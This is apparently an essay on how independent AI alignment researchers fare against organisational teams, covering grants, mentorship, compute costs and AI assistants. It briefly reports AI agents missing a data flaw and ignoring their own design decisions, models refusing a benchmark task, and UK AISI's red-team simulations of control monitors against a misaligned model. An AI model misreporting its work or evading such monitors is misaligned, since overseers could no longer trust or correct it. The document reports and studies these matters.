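Eventually they found a better arrangement, in which Bloom did the analysis and Bailey took over engineering that Bloom would otherwise have had to do later. Bailey uses invented numbers to explain why he contributes more to the research this way than by doing it himself. Suppose Bloom is five times as productive as Bailey at research and twice as productive at engineering. An hour of Bailey's engineering then saves Bloom half an hour, in which Bloom can do as much research as Bailey would in two and a half hours.

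He could not have discovered this alone, since it only works with a partner, but it didn't require an employer. The two men lived in different countries and had a grant, and the improvement came from dividing the work differently. At the end of 2023 Bailey got a job at the UK government's AI task force, the forerunner of UK AISI, where he could use his engineering skills on evaluations.

Hobbhahn went from doing his own research on a nine-month grant to co-founding Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, in 2023. He recommends roughly this path to independent researchers with a good agenda. But co-founding an organisation is rare, so his career is weak evidence of how a typical nine-month grant ends.

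### Refine

Adam Shimi also moved from a grant into an organisation, and then tried to produce more independent thinkers. He finished a doctorate in theoretical computer science in 2020, and in 2021 the LTFF gave him $60,000 for a year of alignment research. Adam Gleave, generally wary of long-term independent research, made an exception for him. Shimi already had research experience, Hubinger was mentoring him for about an hour a week, and he wanted a job but had struggled to find one during the pandemic. He lived in France, where he says self-employed people have trouble renting a flat or getting a loan. A non-profit handled his taxes and paperwork.

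By 2022 Shimi was at Conjecture, a new alignment company, where he ran Refine, an incubator funded by the LTFF. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) argues that the field needed many more approaches, but most mentors worked on a few established ones, so newcomers got help with existing ideas and little encouragement to develop new ones. Refine would give them a little teaching and a lot of feedback on their own ideas. Shimi looked for resourceful people whose thinking was unusual for the field, and hoped some of them would develop distinctive agendas, as Wentworth and Byrnes had.

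The first group took part from August to October 2022. A few weeks later Shimi announced, in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, that he had no plans for another group. His reasons were that aiming fully at the original goal would have taken more effort, and that MATS was already doing a great job of training people for conceptual research and seemed open to some of Refine's ideas. Outside critics of Conjecture concluded from his retrospective that Refine hadn't achieved its goals.

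One short programme is weak evidence that organisations can't produce original researchers. Wentworth took about a year to settle on alignment, and Byrnes spent longer than that on his hobby before he applied for money, so three months was probably too little time to develop an agenda. Refine's host, Conjecture, was also very new. Conjecture (2022) recalls that in its first eight months it was hiring, raising investment and exploring several research agendas while running the incubator. Still, Refine gave people money, feedback and the freedom that Wentworth recommends, and this wasn't enough to produce a group of similarly original researchers by the autumn.

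AFFINE, a later seminar, also tried to help people find new ways of thinking about alignment. It was an intensive retreat where participants tutored each other. In *AFFINE*, the organisers describe a typical evening when someone plans to read a couple of papers but gets drawn into an argument at a whiteboard instead. The argument could waste the evening or make it the most useful one of the month.

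### Teams at MIRI

MIRI had salaried staff and a research programme that its own leaders had chosen, but in December 2020 it announced that this programme, which it had begun in 2017, had largely failed. Neither Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder, nor Nate Soares, then its executive director, had enough hope in the programme to keep it as the main focus. MIRI had kept most of this research private, so outsiders can't judge how much of it was useful despite the failure. If one person on a grant had worked for three years, published almost nothing and then reported failure, many people would have taken it as proof that independent research doesn't work.

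A smaller team at MIRI had a similar disappointment two years later. Thomas Kwa described it in an interview with Raemon and Bird Concept, *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023). He joined in September 2022 as one of three junior researchers, and three more joined over the following months. They wanted to understand how an idealised goal-directed mind would think. They usually worked on a problem for between a few days and a few months, then dropped it because they decided it was intractable or irrelevant. Kwa was underwhelmed by their output and went part-time in March 2023.

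Soares mentored the team for one week in every six, talking with them for about four hours a day. Assuming a five-day week, that averages more than three hours a week, about three times as much as Shimi got from Hubinger. The long gaps between these weeks were the problem. Kwa would have preferred a short meeting every week, but Soares said that would be more of a burden for him. Kwa once asked for other problems that Soares would approve of, and worked on two of them on and off for several months. When he came back for advice, he learned that Soares had never been very excited about either.

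Secrecy made this worse. Soares kept most of his detailed ideas from the team because he thought they might help people build more capable AI, and the team was reluctant to discuss its work with outsiders for the same reason. When they finally talked to another alignment researcher, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner.

But Kwa didn't think the team would have done better alone. Its members had very little research experience, and the point of the project was to learn how Soares thought. Soares, who gives his own side later in the same conversation, had warned them that he would have limited time. Kwa also says he came away thinking more concretely about how minds work.

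In these accounts, having an employer and teammates did not guarantee good support. Kwa had an employer, a famous mentor and up to five teammates, yet his complaints were much like Möhn's. Neither man could tell whether he was making progress, and neither had someone experienced looking at his work every week. Byrnes got better feedback than either of them, even though he worked from home in a city he had refused to leave.

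### Harder work and less valuable work

Some of these obstacles mainly reduced the time people could spend on research. Möhn needed up to a week for each job application, and he had to do his own accounts and save for periods without income. Employers take care of much of this. Someone who chose a job at the Centre for Effective Altruism over independent research and other projects mentioned private healthcare, which helped with the after-effects of a concussion, and a manager who calmed her down when she panicked about a project. These obstacles make independent work harder without making each hour of it less valuable. Money can solve many of them. The LTFF, for example, funded a salary and tutors for Bailey.

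The choice of problem affects how valuable the work is. Byrnes could have had an easier 2025 by staying with neuroscience, but he thought the alignment problem mattered more. He also observes that practically everyone in the field thinks many of the others are working on things that would make the situation worse if they succeeded. For anyone who believes this, it matters little whether those people are efficient. MIRI's programme and Kwa's project suggest that an organisation can give people time and colleagues and still have them work on a problem that yields nothing useful.

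In 2021, the LTFF gave Tegan McCaslin a third grant, of about $80,000, for her work on AI forecasting and strategy. At the time, Daniel Eth, a guest manager at the fund, described three risks of long-term independent research. The research can drift away from what the field needs, the researcher may get too little feedback to improve, and good work may go unnoticed without an organisation to circulate it. Eth thought McCaslin's research had not drifted in this way, but that it had received less attention than it deserved. More attention would have made her reports more useful without changing their quality.

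Some people who work alone find substitutes for colleagues. One independent researcher imagines an engineer, a scientist, a manager and an outsider, holds meetings with them and writes up the minutes. Byrnes writes dialogues with himself when he is stuck. These methods may well help people set priorities or stay motivated. But an imaginary colleague knows only what the researcher knows, and Byrnes needed a real colleague to find the mistake in his draft.

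Motivation is also easy to misread. Bailey thought he was being lazy when he didn't know how to begin, and Byrnes believes he learned a lot during a miserable year. A grantee who feels unproductive may need a clearer task, a different subject or more patience, and it is hard for them to tell which.

That makes it hard to know when to stop. Bailey decided in advance that he would leave the field if he couldn't get a job in it and failed twice to get funding. Möhn met the same conditions when he quit, with no job in alignment and two rejections. Byrnes had one rejection and couldn't take a job without moving. Under Bailey's rule, he would have given up if the next funder had also turned him down. The rule is still sensible for someone who has to earn a living, but it can't distinguish people with no prospects from people who would have a career if their application were forwarded to one more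 funder.

### Missing accounts and misplaced credit

Wentworth and Byrnes are well known because their work found readers and funders. Someone who spent eight months on a grant, made no progress and went back to an ordinary job has little reason to write about it. Möhn wrote about it anyway, and several readers thanked him for showing what it looks like when things don't work out. Bailey wrote partly so that people whose plans had gone wrong could compare themselves with him. He warns that people mostly see impressive research and mistake it for the average.

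Failures inside organisations are hard to find too. Raemon told Kwa that all of his earlier conversations about working with MIRI had been more or less confidential. A junior employee whose project fails may also keep quiet because they need a reference from the person who ran it. Employers sometimes publish reviews, as MIRI and Conjecture did, but these tend to cover whole programmes rather than each person's wasted months. Nobody knows whether more failures go unreported in organisations or among independent researchers.

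A larger problem is that people don't stay in one group. Organisations hire many of the best independent researchers, whose later work then counts as team research. Suppose 100 people start on grants. Twenty would each produce 10 points of research a year wherever they worked, and the other 80 would each produce 2. Within a year, organisations hire 15 of the 20 stronger researchers.

| Group | People | Average points per year |
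|---|---|---|
| Everyone who started on a grant | 100 | 3.6 |
| Those whom organisations hired | 15 | 10 |
| Those still on grants | 85 | 2.5 |

The employees now seem four times as productive as the independents, although in this example getting a job changed nobody's output. The better organisations are at choosing people, the less productive independent research will look. The bias grows if rejected applicants keep working independently, as some MATS fellows did.

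It would be fairer to follow all 100 from the day their grants began and count what they produced anywhere, but this would credit the grants with work that employers paid for and supervised. Bailey's research in government, for example, would count as a result of his upskilling grant. That is partly right for a funder, since he might never have got the job without the grant, but it would mislead someone choosing between a grant and a job offer, because it mixes the results of both.

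Publication dates don't solve the problem either. Bailey's test of deception was done on a fellowship and stayed private. Apollo Research later made a better version and showed it at the UK government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, so anyone who counted published results would credit only Apollo.

Byrnes is still hard to classify. The Astera Institute, a non-profit, has supported his research since August 2022, and he has a coworker, but he seems to choose his own questions. He could count as an independent researcher with a generous funder or as a member of a very loose team. So few people have worked independently for years that moving him from one group to the other could change the result of a comparison.

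A better study would record, month by month, who paid each person, who set the agenda and who read the drafts, and it would include those who left. The LTFF's grant database could supply some of the names, though it leaves out people like Byrnes, whom the fund rejected but someone else funded.

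## Model access, computing power and AI assistants on a small grant

On his upskilling grant, Jay Bailey could build a small transformer from scratch, but no personal grant would pay to train a model the size of Claude or GPT. How much a small budget limits researchers depends on what their work requires. Theorists mainly need time. Experimenters can use open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, or pay for an API, which lets them send questions to a company's model from their own programs. Some research requires access to a frontier model's internals or control over its training.

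### What different kinds of research cost

Theoretical research costs little more than the researcher's living expenses. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists a $100,000 grant to Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning for alignment. The grant paid half of her stipend for two years and MIRI paid the other half, so a year of her work cost about $100,000.

A theorist may also need another researcher's time, which is harder to buy than computing power. One researcher left MIRI in early 2026 and now studies Wentworth's natural abstractions independently. A few hours of explanation from Wentworth provide about a week of material to work through, much of which he has never properly written down. His time is probably the project's scarcest resource. More computing power wouldn't help, and an AI assistant can't explain the unwritten ideas.

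Experiments on open-weight models often need little hardware. A blogger who writes as 152334h quotes a paper on alignment training in which researchers adapted models with 8 billion parameters on one Nvidia H200 chip and models with 32 billion on four. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) puts the price of an H100, a slightly older chip, at $2.50 an hour. At that rate, four chips cost $240 a day, and 50 day-long runs cost $12,000, about a third of an average LTFF grant, though H200s usually cost more. The blogger complained that the quoted passage was the only one in the paper that explained how the researchers had set up the training. An outsider who wants to repeat the work has to guess details that a colleague could ask about.

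Salaries can easily cost more than computing power. In 2023 the LTFF gave $115,411 to a team led by Alex Turner for a post on steering vectors, a way to change a model's behaviour by adding numbers to its internal activity while it runs. The grant covered payments to five people, including their travel and office space.

Experiments through an API can be cheaper still. In 2026 an alignment researcher gave an idea to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which turned it into a test with four conditions, wrote the code, made 400 calls to models and analysed the results. This took about a day, including roughly two hours of the researcher's time. At an assumed five cents per call, the calls would have cost $20, plus the cost of running the agent. One way to find questions for such experiments, described in *Contributing to Technical Research in the AI Safety End Game*, is to start with an odd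 behaviour in a real model, develop a theory that explains it, and use the theory to look for safety failures. Anyone who can pay for a few hundred calls can try this, though they can see only what the model writes, not what happens inside it.

An individual can't afford research that requires access to the inside of a frontier model. One estimate puts the cost of the final training run of GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025, at $400 million. Research that needs this access includes putting safety methods into products, where engineers must reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. MATS concluded from its interviews with employers that nobody can study this outside the frontier labs.

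### Irving's change of mind

Geoffrey Irving once thought that most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside AI companies, because they had the best models and could run experiments at full scale. When he left DeepMind for UK AISI in December 2023, he expected to give up technical research and advise on policy. In *Reflections on AISI*, written as he prepared to leave the institute, he calls his earlier view "a bad take".

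He still thinks some research is easiest inside a company, such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) at full scale and work that needs full access to the internals of the most capable models. But people who work there can come to believe that this is the only research that matters. He thinks this belief, along with shared tastes and some groupthink, leads company safety teams to try only a fairly narrow range of strategies, which may not be enough.

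UK AISI's research on control shows that outsiders can sometimes study a problem without access to a developer's systems. When the research began, no developer had defences against a misaligned model for the institute to test, so its researchers simulated some, with one side building defences and the other attacking them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since started using monitors of this general kind, though Irving doesn't say that they got the idea from UK AISI.

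Irving's evidence comes from a large government team with experienced research directors and access to ministers' advisers. When he says that independent research matters, he means research independent of AI companies, and his next step is to start a non-profit, not to work alone. His experience is a good reason to fund well-staffed groups outside the companies, but a much weaker reason to fund one person. A lone researcher can still also choose a strategy that company teams neglect, if it needs only theory or models that anyone can use.

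### Help with computing and access in 2026

Outsiders can get computing power more easily than access to a frontier model's internals. BlueDot's Rapid Grants average a little over $3,000, enough to rent one H100 continuously for 50 days at $2.50 an hour. Foresight Institute and OpenAI's fellowship also provide computing power. Paying customers can get some help without a research proposal. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, reports that in October OpenAI introduced API credits for some ChatGPT subscribers, after Anthropic had announced a new benefit for its Max and Team plans.

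None of these lets an outsider study the inside of a frontier model. OpenAI's fellows, for example, can't use its internal systems. Some of the organisations MATS interviewed wanted fellowships to provide shared computing clusters and large codebases to practise on. These would make fellows better engineers and perhaps easier to hire, but wouldn't give them a frontier model to study.

### Fourteen days at OpenAI's rate

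AI companies also give their researchers far more help from AI than an individual could buy. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 of coding agents a day in October 2026, at list prices. The totals in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* give an average grant of about $34,600 for the year to March 2023. With nothing set aside for living costs, that grant would pay for about 14 days at the median OpenAI researcher's rate, or a day and a half at the 90th-percentile rate of $23,000 a day.

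The result depends heavily on which month's spending the calculation uses. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* describes the recent trend. The investor Tunguz (2026) puts median spending in late March at $14 a day, OpenAI reported more than $600 by mid-August, and TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) gives $1,500 for September.

| Month in 2026 | Median researcher's daily use | Days that $34,600 would buy |
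|---|---|---|
| March | $14 | About 2,500 |
| August | More than $600 | Fewer than 58 |
| September | $1,500 | 23 |
| October | $2,400 | 14 |

The March figure may be the most useful one for a grantee. OpenAI's researchers were already doing frontier research then, and the median researcher's AI use would cost about $3,500 over 250 working days, which a person on a grant could afford.

The October figure also exaggerates the gap in other ways. OpenAI presumably spends less than list price to run its own models, and its researchers don't pay the bill, so they may use agents for tasks that are barely worth the cost. Much of their work, such as watching over training runs, has no equivalent in a small project. An individual can also use cheaper models for routine work, such as Terra and Luna, which OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced alongside the flagship in July. Careful engineering also helps.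 Jaffe and Sherburn cut one part of their API costs about fivefold, with no loss of performance, by making a small change to how their software reused earlier text.

But the $2,400 covers only coding agents, not the chips for experiments, and OpenAI's researchers have far more of those too. The average grant has not kept pace either. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports 141 LTFF grants worth $5.36 million, an average of $38,000, which would buy less than a day and a half more.

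### What an assistant can replace

Many researchers now use AI for work they once gave to others. The computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos, whom Willison quotes, used to explore a new idea by building something clumsy himself or asking a student to run a quick test. By February 2026 he could get a first answer with "just me, Claude Code, and a few days of GPU time".

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the company's newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. In another survey, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep their AI agents for three months. These choices were hypothetical, and the respondents work for a company that sells such agents. But the results are consistent with the Procter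 & Gamble experiment, where one person with a 2024 model matched a pair without AI.

A good colleague also helps someone decide which experiment to run. Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. *TasteVal* tests design and interpretation on eight machine-learning tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. A human expert or an AI model decided which experiments to run, and the same coding agent carried them all out, so programming skill made no difference. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and compared the models with the best human attempt.

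The strongest model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert, meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including computing, compared with $9,123 for an expert. An average LTFF grant would therefore pay for about 120 attempts by the model but fewer than four by an expert. Frontier models' efficiency on these tasks has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so assistants are probably worth another try for anyone who found them useless a year ago.

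However, the tasks are easier to score than most alignment research. A program scored each attempt and gave the model the result. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores from two earlier models on four of the tasks, the models' efficiency fell by about half, though with so few tasks this could be chance. The researchers also chose all the problems themselves. They checked 540 of the models' final submissions for any component that didn't already exist in the literature and found none. The experts' submissions had none either, so a week on a well-defined task may not leave much room for invention.

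METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, warns that agents may solve "textbook" problems well without being able to improve highly optimised frontier systems. This may matter less to a person on a grant, whose experiments are usually small. The lack of a clear score matters more, and suggests that an assistant would help most with the fast, checkable experiments that Ngo recommends to newcomers, and least with the questions that interest Wentworth and tsvibt.

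Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes a setup closer to a whole team. Several copies of Claude proposed their own ideas for alignment experiments, ran them and shared the results on a forum. Each copy started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion so that they wouldn't all pursue nearly the same idea. A lone researcher could set up a smaller version and get some of the variety that twelve people with different ideas would provide. But Anthropic's agents also had a server that scored every idea, and many alignment questions have no comparable way to score ideas.

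At OpenAI, people still supply most of the main ideas. Infobae reports that researchers who worked on the first stage of training for GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent. One researcher had no confidence that people would stay ahead for long. While people are still ahead, someone with unusually good ideas and few helpers may gain more from AI than someone whose main strength is carrying out other people's plans.

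### Who can check the work

An assistant is less useful to someone who can't tell when it is wrong. In the experiment with 400 calls, the researcher used eight agents to evaluate the results. A flaw in the data affected 68% of the runs, and only one of the eight reported it. The coding agent also ignored a design decision it had written down. The researcher caught these mistakes, but a newcomer might have published the result.

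Jaffe and Sherburn noticed a similar weakness. The strongest human experts first repeated the same experiment to measure how much the score varied, then dismissed any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment. Someone who works alone with such an assistant gets many more results but has no colleague to question whether the best one was luck. Even at OpenAI, some researchers complain that agents produce "AI slop" that people have to review closely before scaling it up.

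A newcomer without a mentor has the most to gain from an AI assistant's feedback but is also the worst at judging whether it is right, and MATS's employers found that senior engineers used AI tools much better than junior ones. Byrnes or Wentworth could probably use an assistant well without supervision, but Möhn needed someone to tell him that he was studying the wrong things. A current model might have told him so if he had asked, but he didn't know to ask.

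*OpenAI opens the books on its AI research intern* (Mink) argues that frontier labs benefit from seeing new models early and from having the budget to use them on a large scale. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. Use outside the company was growing quickly but was lower and more uneven.

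Outsiders also depend on the model provider's rules. Both Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused to work on one of the eight tasks in *TasteVal*. A grant-funded researcher whose model refuses a task has to switch models or change the research question.

It is uncertain how much a large budget adds. Jaffe and Sherburn made one model think for longer between experiments, which raised the total cost by 53% and the model's efficiency by an estimated 38%, but the confidence interval for the efficiency gain includes zero. If this is typical, the first few thousand dollars spent on AI help far more than the next few hundred thousand.

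AI could therefore make a lone researcher more productive and still leave them further behind a company team. Suppose someone on a $60,000 grant spends another $5,000 a year on AI and doubles their output. Meanwhile, a company researcher who costs $200,000 uses $600,000 of AI ($2,400 a day for 250 days) and triples theirs. All the scores in the table are invented.

| Researcher | Points per year | Cost | Points per $100,000 |
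|---|---|---|---|
| On a grant, without AI | 4 | $60,000 | 6.7 |
| On a grant, with AI | 8 | $65,000 | 12.3 |
| In a company, without AI | 10 | $200,000 | 5 |
| In a company, with AI | 30 | $800,000 | 3.8 |

The gap in output grows from 6 points to 22, but the grant becomes a better use of money. The company researcher would have to produce about 98 points to match its value for money. Someone who expects very powerful AI within a few years may care more about the 30 points than about the cost, especially since the company pays it rather than alignment donors. Those donors mostly choose between individuals and small non-profits, and both pay the same prices for AI. A non-profit with three researchers can't match OpenAI's spending either, but each researcher has two colleagues nearby who can check an agent's results and notice that most of the data is wrong.
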